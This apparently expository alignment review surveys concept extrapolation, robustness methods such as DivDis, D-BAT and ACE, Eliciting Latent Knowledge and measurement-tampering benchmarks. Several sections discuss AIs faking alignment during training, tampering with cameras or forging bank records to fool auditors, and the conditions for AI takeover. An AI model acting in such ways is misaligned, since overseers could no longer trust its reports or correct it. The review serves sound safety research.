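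Armstrong can answer that the AI's goal should be whatever the mechanism produces, so the AI would have no reason to skip the mechanism. That would work if developers could give the AI that goal, but doing so means making a highly capable AI pursue something they chose, which is the diamond problem again with a more complicated target. The photograph benchmark can't show whether this is possible, because a classifier gains nothing by ignoring the label a person picks.

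### Whether the premise is right

Several researchers reject Soares's starting point. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that it is easier to judge outcomes than to bring them about, so an AI's grasp of values should extend further than its abilities. He gives five reasons:

- Developers often get good results from a small reward model, which learns to score outputs as people would. They attach it to a much larger network, sometimes as a single layer.
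- An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to handle.
- Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one.
- People seldom mistake bad situations for good ones. More often they don't know what they want or can't get it.
- Young children know whether they like a new situation long before they can do much about it.

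Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. A small reward model relies on the large network beneath it to represent the situation, so its size doesn't show that judging is easy. Most people would struggle to judge Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears even if they knew all the facts.

Millidge also concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on learned habits and partly on planning. He warns that a policy trained directly against a weaker reward model could find cases that the reward model scores wrongly. Soares could accept most of the rest of Millidge's argument, because he already expects AIs to answer moral questions well and worries about what they will pursue. Millidge's position is also a problem for Armstrong, because if an AI picks up a good grasp of human values from ordinary training, it has less need of a special method for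 extending them. Concept extrapolation would then be most useful for dealing with the flaws that a strong optimiser seeks out.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution and is a poor guide to how AI training will go. As Byrnes summarises the argument, humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, and language models already resemble humans in this respect, so there is no reason to expect another leap of the same kind.

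Byrnes thinks this leaves out most of what makes human progress possible. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build further ideas on those. Byrnes judged in early 2025 that publicly available models couldn't do all of this to any significant degree without people. He uses "sharp left turn" for the change to AIs that can, and he doesn't think it has to happen overnight.

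This account more clearly describes gains that don't come from training. An AI that keeps discovering things also keeps creating situations unlike those it was trained in. Humans have done the same. Their ancestors could satisfy a taste for beautiful views by climbing a hill, and people can now satisfy it by playing a video game.

Byrnes accepts that preferences can reach beyond abilities. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one, and an AI with such preferences could apply them to many things nobody can do yet. The two sides disagree about whether those motivations would last as the AI's ideas and options kept changing. People could help by staying involved at every step, as they do with current models, but Byrnes doesn't expect this to last. He thinks the AI might apply its inventiveness only to the tasks people give it and never rethink its own motives,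 but he says that would depend on how developers built it.

Developers might also make a learned concept, such as human flourishing, the AI's explicit goal. Humans did not evolve to have genetic fitness as an explicit goal in this way. One commenter on the review argued that goals stated in terms of such concepts should generalise further than the crude rewards humans evolved with. Byrnes replied that there is no precedent for this, and he leans towards pessimism. He expects the AI's basic picture of the world to go through repeated major changes. Each would be a case of model splintering, so concept extrapolation would have to work each time, without people correcting it. Even if Soares is right that concept extrapolation doesn't aim a system, a system aimed in this way would still depend on it.

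### Whether a safe AI has to maximise anything

The diamond example sets a demanding standard because the AI must keep pursuing one outcome however capable it becomes. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* before he joined Anthropic, thinks developers don't need to meet it. He accepts that an AI that pushed slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would create a world almost worthless to people. He concludes that developers should avoid building such AIs and build ones that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error.

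Carlsmith has in mind an AI that checks whether an action follows its instructions and refrains if it doesn't. He compares it to a person who refuses to tell a lie now even though refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. That person isn't trying to minimise the number of lies. In the same way, the AI would obey an order to shut down even though it could then obey no further orders. It could still plan years ahead to make money for its owner, as long as it gave enough weight to a second instruction not to break the law.

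Carlsmith argues that whether such an AI turns against people depends on how much it wants power compared with how content it is without it, how averse it is to the forbidden routes to power, how much it fears failing, and which routes people have managed to block. A strange desire for power would therefore not be enough to cause a takeover unless taking over had almost no downside for the AI. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume there would be almost no downside.

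If Carlsmith is right, being unable to build a diamond maximiser is less alarming than Soares suggests, and concept extrapolation has fewer concepts to extend. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* leaves several problems open. An AI with a long-term goal may find the nearest harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. It may pretend to be aligned during training. Its motives must also carry over safely to new situations on the first try that really matters, which is harder to predict if those motives are alien. Concept extrapolation could help extend a prohibition to plans nobody listed, but it has no obvious way to deal with an AI that pretends to be aligned.

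Carlsmith focuses mainly on AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people align later AIs. Soares could agree that these intermediate AIs might behave well and still expect trouble when a later one becomes much more capable.

### What current models can show

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. He thinks fairly basic training methods have already produced good behaviour that generalises reasonably well. He also notes that language models learn concepts such as honesty early on from human writing, whereas humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to aim them at. He grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

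Experimental results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training models on documents chosen to encourage aligned behaviour. The training affected behaviour in tests that resembled the documents, but the effect shrank as the resemblance decreased. On more realistic tests of chat and agent tasks, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. Other methods generalize better. For example, rewarding a model for beneficial behaviour only in health has reduced deception in tests unrelated to health.

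So whether alignment training generalizes to unfamiliar situations depends on the method. These experiments don't show whether alignment keeps pace with capability, because they don't follow a system whose abilities grow through its own discoveries.

Soares said in advance that good results on early systems wouldn't reassure him. He imagines a company that trains its AI to follow instructions in many games, to let certain characters remove it from play, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy, and then the sharp left turn happens. He adds that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a more intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. OpenAI's negative result also gives him little support, because his theory allows for either outcome before the turn.

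He admits that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could AIs that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't say beforehand which levels.

Byrnes's version is easier to test because it specifies the change to look for. One commenter told him that developers now give models a very detailed picture of human values, and that gradual progress lets them fix problems along the way. Byrnes answered that the models of the time weren't evidence either way, because none had gone through the change. How far this still holds depends on how much newer systems can discover and retain on their own. To test concept extrapolation directly, researchers would take an agent that had successfully extended its goal once, let it keep learning without correction,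 and see whether it revised the goal properly the next time its concepts no longer fit the situation.

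## Whether ordinary robustness research already does the work

A machine-learning researcher could accept everything Armstrong says about ambiguous photographs and still think concept extrapolation is a new name for existing robustness research. Robustness research studies how to keep a model accurate when new data differ from its training data. It already includes methods that train several models to agree on labelled examples and disagree on new ones.

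A good deal of evidence supports this. In February 2022, the month Aligned AI launched, Lee et al. posted a method called DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate". Their candidates are all functions whose error on the training distribution is below a small threshold, and they argue that the training data give no reason to prefer one to another. To make this set manageable, they count two functions as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar method, D-BAT, in *Agree to Disagree*. In their paper on ACE, Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that both methods resemble theirs and that all three were developed at about the same time.

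Soares's example of the collapsed lung and the chest drain is also the first example in the DivDis paper. Lee et al. tested DivDis on a large collection of chest X-rays. For patients without a drain, the probability that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one was 0.717 after standard training and 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it was about 0.90 either way. So DivDis was already aimed at Soares's example, though it helped only slightly.

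### How the three methods produce candidates

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train two or more classifiers to fit the labelled examples and add a penalty that depends on the unlabelled ones, but they differ in what they penalise.

DivDis minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first is each classifier's error on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of classifiers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one classifier's answers reveal about the other's. The third, which is optional, penalises a classifier if the proportions of its answers differ from those the researchers expect. Without it, a classifier might give the same answer to every unlabelled example.

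Lee et al. chose mutual information over disagreement alone because a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another disagrees with it completely but relies on exactly the same features. If a classifier labels half the photographs happy, its mutual information with an identical classifier is ln 2, or about 0.69, and so is its mutual information with its exact opposite. Mutual information is zero when the two classifiers' answers are independent, as they would be if one went by the face, the other went by the word, and all four combinations of face and word were equally common.

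D-BAT trains its models one after the other. The first learns in the usual way. The second has to fit the same labels, but also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. If the two models give "happy" the probabilities p and q, the penalty for a photograph is

−ln[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

The quantity in brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the bracket is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the penalty is about 0.20. If both give it 0.9, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the penalty is about 1.71.

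This causes trouble when the models ought to agree. Suppose only ten of 100 unlabelled photographs have a word that conflicts with the face. A model that goes by expression and a model that goes by the word, each 90% confident, would incur a penalty of 1.71 on each of ninety photographs and 0.20 on each of the other ten, an average of about 1.56. If the second model instead reversed the first one's answer on every new photograph, the average would be only 0.20. It would also have to fit the training photographs, which it could do if it could tell them from the new ones, for example by a difference in lighting. But it would then label a smiling person marked HAPPY as sad, which makes it useless as a candidate. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when telling the two sets of data apart is easier than learning a different feature.

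DivDis has a milder version of the same problem. With the same 100 photographs, half of them happy by each standard, the mutual information between expression and word is about 0.37. A pair of classifiers that disagreed on half the photographs could reduce it to zero, so the penalty on mutual information favours that pair over the correct one.

Daniels and colleagues state this more generally using the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled examples on which the true concepts disagree. They prove, for two concepts, that DivDis's penalty is lowest for the true pair only when the concepts are statistically independent. With balanced classes, this means a mix rate of 50%. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the true pair only when the mix rate is 100%. Researchers can limit the damage by giving the penalty a small weight, but they have to know how small to make it.

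ACE penalises the classifiers only on the examples where they are already most likely to disagree. It works as follows:

1. For every unlabelled photograph, the algorithm computes the probability that the first classifier answers "happy" and the second "sad", and the probability of the reverse.
2. It selects the photographs with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement. The number it selects depends on a lower bound that the researchers set for the mix rate.
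3. It treats these disagreements as if they were correct labels and trains both classifiers to be more confident in them.
4. It repeats this with each new batch, and raises the lower bound gradually from zero over the course of training.

In the image experiments, each batch contained 64 unlabelled images. With a lower bound of 10%, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, the algorithm would select three images of each kind and ignore the other 58. The loss for a selected image falls as the classifiers become more confident in their opposing answers, from about 1.02 when both are 60% confident to 0.21 when both are 90% confident, so training can turn small chance differences between them into two distinct rules.

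Daniels and colleagues also prove that ACE gives the true pair the best possible score as long as the lower bound doesn't exceed the true mix rate. They point out that ordinary training does the same, since it never penalises the true pair either. The proof therefore shows that ACE doesn't push the classifiers away from the right answer, but not that they will find it.

ACE trains its classifiers to be confident, which moves the boundaries between their categories into regions with few examples. This helps if human concepts correspond to natural clusters in the data, with gaps between them. ACE relies on this assumption, which Daniels and colleagues support by appealing to the natural abstractions hypothesis. That hypothesis is behind one of the few research programmes that Soares thought might help with the core difficulty. The assumption is plausible for smiles and printed words, but much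 less obviously true of "manipulation" or "consent".

### Tests on images and text

Lee et al. turned three datasets that robustness researchers already used into tests like Aligned AI's smiling-face benchmark. They removed every training example in which the intended feature and the misleading one indicated different labels.

In their version of Waterbirds, every training picture shows either a waterbird against water or a landbird against land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. In one test, the intended label is whether the person's mouth is slightly open, and the misleading feature is lipstick. In another, the label is whether the face is attractive, and the misleading feature is a smile. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading feature is a negative word such as "never"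 or "nobody", which is associated with contradiction.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the percentage a model gets right on the combination of label and misleading feature where it does worst. Just Train Twice and Group DRO are established robustness methods that give extra weight to groups or examples on which a model does badly.

| Test | Guessing | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
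|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA, open mouth | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA, attractive | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

The comparison favours DivDis, and Lee et al. expected the older methods to fail. Those methods need at least a few labelled exceptions to give weight to, and here there were none. DivDis also had unlabelled data from the new situation and 16 labels to choose between its two classifiers. But the results show that most robustness methods don't solve the problem Armstrong described, so only the small group of methods that generate several candidates can support the objection.

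Those methods succeed mainly because of the generation step. When Lee et al. trained two ordinary models on Waterbirds and used labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, because both models had learned to rely on the background. With DivDis's two classifiers, it was 82.4%. Choosing between good candidates also takes very few labels. In these tests, DivDis with four labels from the new situation did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a model. This supports Armstrong's decision to work on generating candidates first.

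The results are weaker when there are more than two features to find. In one test, each image combined four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and an object such as a car. All four predicted the label perfectly in training. Lee et al. trained four classifiers and measured how well the best of them followed each feature:

| Feature | Best DivDis classifier | Ceiling |
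|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Object | 53.4 | 68.7 |

Guessing would score 50%, so DivDis hardly found the object. The pictures were tiny, but doubling the resolution didn't help it find the object. With only two classifiers, the scores for all four features were lower. Researchers therefore need some idea of how many features there are, and even then the method favours those that are easy for a network to learn.

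### How much depends on the unlabelled data

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with two features, D-BAT's second model will learn the feature the first one ignored, provided the unlabelled data contains new combinations of the features.

The D-BAT experiments show how much the choice of unlabelled data can matter. In one, each training image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a car or a truck, and the model was supposed to classify the image by the vehicle. Standard training scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. D-BAT scored 73.3% when its unlabelled images came from the same source as the test, but only 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things, with no cars or trucks. On a test with coloured digits, however, it scored about 90% whether or not the unlabelled images contained the digits used in the test. So related data can be enough, but it is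 hard to know beforehand whether it will be.

The learner's built-in biases also matter. D-BAT works best when one feature is clearly simpler, because the first model learns that feature alone and the second has to use a different one. If neither is simpler, the first model may learn a mixture of the two. Daniels and colleagues ran D-BAT on the original Waterbirds data, which includes some labelled exceptions, and its accuracy at identifying birds was only 60.2%. When they supplied separate labels for the background, so that the first model learned the background properly, accuracy rose to 89.6%.

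Part of that poor score probably comes from tuning. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds without such labels. Daniels and colleagues gave the disagreement penalty a weight of 0.15, although they note that its inventors found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. They were trying not to use labels from the new situation to tune the methods, which is a fair restriction, since someone facing a new situation wouldn't have many. But the comparison therefore shows how hard D-BAT is to tune without those labels more than how well it can perform.

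Results on real data shifts are mixed. In the largest test, which used more than a million tissue images, models had to detect tumours in samples from hospitals that supplied no labelled training data. DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with images from a different one, compared with 80.3% for standard training. However, D-BAT improved a single model's accuracy only from 50.4% to 51.1% on a dataset of household and office objects in 65 categories, which is within the margin of error. Nobody had designed a misleading feature into either dataset, so it is hard to say why D-BAT helped so much more with tumours.

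Existing methods can also help a system recognise unfamiliar situations, an ability Armstrong considers valuable by itself. Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of four models on five categories of images, then tested them on images from other categories. Ordinary sets were often more than 90% confident. Sets trained with D-BAT were mostly less than 70% confident, and they were almost as accurate as ordinary sets on familiar images (91.2% compared with 92%).

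### What ACE adds

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and standard training on six datasets with complete spurious correlations. Five datasets contained images or simple two-dimensional points, and one contained text. The researchers varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and scored each method on how well its two classifiers matched the two human concepts.

The results followed the theory fairly closely. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both got worse as the rate moved away from those values. ACE with a lower bound of 10% beat every other method when the true rate was 10%. ACE with a lower bound of 50% did best at rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. On the more realistic datasets, ACE with the 50% bound roughly matched or beat the other methods on worst-group accuracy.

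In these tests, the researchers used the correct answers to match classifiers to concepts. They therefore measured only the generation step, and a user would still have to choose which classifier to use.

The size of the improvement is clearer on the ordinary Waterbirds data. ACE with the 50% bound identified birds with 92.8% accuracy and DivDis with 91.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. But ACE's other classifier identified the background with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. ACE's advantage was therefore in isolating the unintended feature. This is useful because a person can choose more reliably between "bird" and "background" than between "bird" and a mixture of the two.

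ACE still requires its users to know something about the new situation, because they have to set the lower bound and decide whether both kinds of disagreement are about equally common. In the CelebA test, which used hair colour and gender, one kind made up almost all the conflicts, and a version of ACE designed for balanced data did noticeably worse on such datasets. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with many different bounds and choosing the highest one that doesn't make the loss much worse. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on real ones, but they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off. They also acknowledge that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

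The lowest mix rate in the published experiments was 10%, which may be the most serious limitation for alignment. A system in ordinary use might meet a dangerous ambiguity once in ten thousand cases, so most batches of 64 would contain no ambiguous example. With the evenly split version of ACE, a lower bound under about 3% would select no images from such a batch, and a higher bound would force the classifiers to disagree where they shouldn't. Larger batches or a search for unusual cases might solve this, but the experiments don't show that they do.

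### From classifiers to an agent

The CoinRun experiment is the main evidence that these methods can apply to goals. Armstrong and colleagues say they know of no earlier use of this kind of diversification in reinforcement learning.

They followed the design of an earlier experiment by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and his co-authors. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. The coin is often on the way to the right-hand end, so a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time. The standard agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the wall at the far end.

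The ACE agent then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards, mostly by moving right, and recorded the first 50 steps in each. The algorithm used these recordings and the original training data to produce two candidate reward functions. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. The figure rose to 71.70% when a person chose the coin from a pair of pictures and the agent trained a little longer on the new levels with the matching candidate as its reward. This agent turned back for coins it had passed. In another level, it jumped straight to a coin near some monsters, while the standard agent stayed where it was.

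The choice between two pictures therefore changed what the agent did. This partly answers the complaint that picking the right label for a photograph has nothing to do with behaviour. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained with the true reward on levels with moved coins would do, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill at the game. They also didn't try DivDis or D-BAT on the same recordings, so the experiment supports the two-step approach in general but provides little evidence about ACE in particular. ACE was also proprietary, which made the result harder for others to check.

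### What remains distinctive

The objection is largely right about the algorithms. DivDis and D-BAT already handled complete spurious correlations in 2022, and ACE improves on them mainly when ambiguous cases are a minority. That is useful, since most new situations are probably like this, but it builds on a method that robustness researchers already had.

Applying the method to goals is a larger step. A classifier that relies on the wrong feature makes mistakes on the photographs it is given, but an agent with the wrong reward can create more of the situations in which that reward is wrong, as in Armstrong's example of a system that writes HAPPY across miserable faces. Unlabelled data from before the agent acted would then be a poor guide to what it meets afterwards. Researchers have used ensembles of reward models to deal with related problems, so work on this isn't unique to concept extrapolation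 either, but few robustness benchmarks for classifiers test for this problem. CoinRun doesn't test for it much, because the agent can't move the coin or change what counts as one.

The most distinctive part of Armstrong's programme is the plan to repeat the process every time a system's model of the world changes. Ordinary robustness research usually deals with one known shift between two datasets, as do all the experiments described here, including those with ACE.

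Errors could accumulate over repeated extensions. If each extension preserved the intended goal 95% of the time, failures were independent, and nobody corrected them, the goal would survive ten extensions about 60% of the time. The real numbers could be much better or worse.

### Alignment as generalisation across requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) uses learning theory to address some of the same problems in a different way. It argues that researchers should stop trying to express an entire intention in one training objective. It suggests using a large collection of specific requirements instead and asking whether a system that meets some of them will also meet the others.

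The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drift slightly to the left or right, and a model can improve its average score by predicting this drift more accurately. Meanwhile, it may get worse at avoiding rare hazards, which hardly affect the average, making the car more dangerous even as its score improves.

Each requirement in their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, combines a way of measuring error, a distribution of situations in which to measure it, and a threshold for acceptable error. One requirement might concern ordinary driving and another hazards. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection. Exceeding one requirement doesn't offset violating another, so excellent imitation on a wide road can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. The name comes from "probably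 approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

The theory gives exact guarantees for testing a finished system. Suppose all errors lie between 0 and 1, and the developers want to know whether the system exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of requirements. They draw 120 requirements at random and test each on 35 fresh examples, for a total of 4,200. If the system were that bad, it would pass all 120 tests at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds however the system works and however complicated it is. But it applies only to a system fixed before the tests, so developers who use the results to improve the system need fresh requirements to test the new version.

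Estimating the exact gap between performance on the training requirements and performance on the whole collection takes more data. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's method, the number of requirements and examples grows with the square of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about four times as many. They prove no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

They also describe proxy-boosting, a way to train for many requirements at once. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models met poorly. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it runs. Its average error is acceptable on every training requirement under certain assumptions, including that some single model could meet almost all the requirements with room to spare and that ordinary training can find good enough models for every weighting.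 The guarantee covers only the average over the models, so an individual model might still violate a requirement badly.

The proposal acknowledges that its hardest questions remain open. It doesn't establish in general how many training requirements a system must meet before it will also meet unseen ones, or explain how to build a collection of requirements that faithfully represents what people want. Many near-duplicates would add little, and the weight given to each requirement affects what the guarantee means. The proposal suggests that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warns that the agent might share blind spots with the system it is meant to test.

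These gaps are close to the problem that concept extrapolation tries to solve. If every requirement for the emotion detector used smiling faces marked HAPPY and unsmiling faces marked SAD, a classifier that relied only on the word would pass them all, and the guarantee would be correct but useless. To rule it out, somebody has to think of including a smiling face marked SAD. A generation step could help by producing two classifiers that meet all the existing requirements and searching for inputs on which they disagree. A person could then turn what it finds into a new requirement.

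The guarantee also assumes that the requirements used for testing come from the same distribution as the ones that matter later. A change in the system's model of the world can break that assumption. The chemical plant's AI, for example, might pass every test based on known pollutants before it discovered the new compounds. Developers can use Aligned-PAC learning to see how much evidence they have about the requirements they can already sample, but not to work out how to write the requirement for the new compounds or who could judge whether the AI had met it.

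## What happens when humans cannot settle the ambiguity

How hard it is to choose among candidates depends on what people can find out. Anyone can say at once whether a smiling face marked SAD should count as happy. An engineer judging a plan to redesign a chemical plant might need weeks of calculation, or help from an AI. If the plan relies on chemistry that no human understands, nobody can check it. People could know every fact about the semi-sentient teddy bears and still have no settled view about whether to make them.

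### How many answers it takes

Choosing takes little effort when a person can answer at once. If each question splits the remaining candidates evenly, three correct labels narrow eight candidates to one. Doubling the number of candidates adds only one question, so ten labels are enough for 1,024. Lee et al. likewise needed very few labels to choose between their classifiers. But if each question separates only one candidate from the others, narrowing eight to one can take seven labels.

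Mistakes matter because one wrong label can eliminate the right candidate. If a labeller gets each answer wrong 10% of the time, independently, the chance of three correct answers in a row is only 73%. Asking five people each question and taking the majority helps a lot. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are, and the probability of that is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

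or about 0.9%. The chance of getting all three questions right rises to about 97%, at a cost of fifteen answers.

Relying on several people's judgments assumes that they make mistakes independently. If a doctored picture fools everyone in the same way, asking more people won't help. Shared mistakes are also worse for training, because a model can learn to reproduce a consistent error but not a random one.

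### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a situation in which consistent errors are the main danger. An AI protects a diamond by operating a building full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and the AI searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras.

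The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. So the developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on easy scenarios, where a weaker AI runs the building and people are sure what happened.

At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and gives the answer that the predictor's information supports. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened:

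| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters are candidates for the meaning of "the diamond is in the room", and the faked video is an ambiguous case. Having a person label the ambiguous cases works for photographs, but it would make things worse here. The person will say that the diamond is there, and that label selects the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues point out that human mistakes in the original training data have the same effect, because the human simulator copies them and the direct translator doesn't.

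Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to plain facts that people would understand if someone told them, and leave out borderline cases and disputes about values. People need to know whether the diamond is there, which is a simple question that doesn't require a better definition of "diamond".

More cameras would help, but an AI that searches for plans that look good will also find plans that fool all the cameras. Suppose it considers 100,000 plans, of which ten protect the diamond and a hundred fool every camera. All 110 look equally good, so it has about a 91% chance of picking one that leaves the diamond unprotected. If a new camera exposes half of the deceptive plans, the chance falls only to 83%.

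### How far help can go

People can often answer harder questions with help. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the building, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. In their example, a camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, so training now penalises a reporter that only imitates the observer.

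However, a reporter that checked for all hundred flaws would match the operator's labels without being the direct translator. It would simulate a very thorough person and would still miss an attack based on physics no human knows.

AI assistants could reduce this gap by teaching people new science, so that the operator could carry out and label more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. They object that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. The AI that runs the building might therefore have learned things that no assistant could teach people with a similar amount of computation, and it could use them to tamper with the camera.

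These objections challenge whether the method is guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible way it could fail, because they want one that works however capable AI becomes. They show that help might run out, but not that it will for any particular system. Until it does, a label that takes engineers weeks to calculate is as useful for choosing a candidate as one that a child gives at a glance.

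A generation step could also help if it produced both reporters, because people could treat their disagreement as a warning and reject the plan without knowing which reporter was right. But it is hard to ensure that one of the candidates is the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") considers the similar idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. In its counterexample, a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers vary a great deal but don't track the truth. A method that rewards disagreement could likewise end up with a human simulator and a noisy copy of it.

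### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of this problem using four collections of texts. Each text describes some events and comes with several measurements of whether the outcome was good. The measurements are always correct in the trusted examples, but in some untrusted examples they are all positive even though the outcome was bad. The paper calls these cases fake positives. The task is to tell fake positives from real ones without knowing the true outcome of any untrusted example.

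One collection consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that contains a diamond. The three measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has already rigged the other two measurements.

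For another collection, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit. In some of them, the AI instead forges the bank's website and the transaction records. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. GPT-4 also decides whether the money is really there.

Daniels and colleagues tried ACE, which trains classifiers to disagree on selected unlabelled examples, on these two collections. They gave it:

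- the trusted examples with their labels;
- the untrusted examples, treated as unlabelled;
- a lower bound of 10% on how often the measurements and the truth disagree, when the actual rate of fake positives was about 10%;
- the direction of the disagreement, which is that the measurements look good and the outcome is bad.

With the last item, no human has to choose between the two classifiers or recognise a fake. If tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, the classifier that outputs "bad" whenever the two disagree must be the correct one. This improves on asking a person, but it requires knowing whether the deception makes outcomes look better or worse. It is usually reasonable to assume "better" when an AI benefits from appearing successful. That assumption may not hold perfectly even here, because some of the stories include an outsider who tries to make the AI look as if it has failed.

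The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. One simple baseline was a probe (a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input) trained only on the trusted examples. The other was the model's own prediction that all the measurements would be positive. ACE and DivDis both beat these baselines, and ACE did better than DivDis, particularly on the stories.

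The best method was one Roger and colleagues had designed for the task. It scored 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories, and ACE came within about 0.01 of it on the diamond programs. At 0.985, a fake would outrank a real positive in about 1.5% of pairs. A user would still have to decide how high a score must be to trust it, without true answers to guide the choice.

That method learns from failed tampering. If one measurement indicates that the diamond is there and another indicates that it isn't, something has probably interfered with them. The method trains a probe to recognise such examples, then applies it to cases where all the measurements agree. ACE didn't use the untrusted measurements, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it might be useful against an AI skilled enough to tamper without ever failing.

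This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The two collections they left out would have been more informative, because failed attempts there leave no strong evidence. One of these, the most realistic of the four, consists of programs that may pass every test and still be wrong. None of the specialised methods that Roger and colleagues tried did better on this collection than simple baselines.

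In these experiments, the researchers wrote the tricks themselves or asked GPT-4 to invent them, so no AI chose to tamper with anything. Daniels, the first author of the ACE paper, has written that people can't construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do, though he still considers the benchmark a useful testbed. ACE's result therefore shows that a generation step can help when nobody can check individual answers, provided people know roughly how often the measurements mislead them and in which direction.

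### Being cautious across candidates

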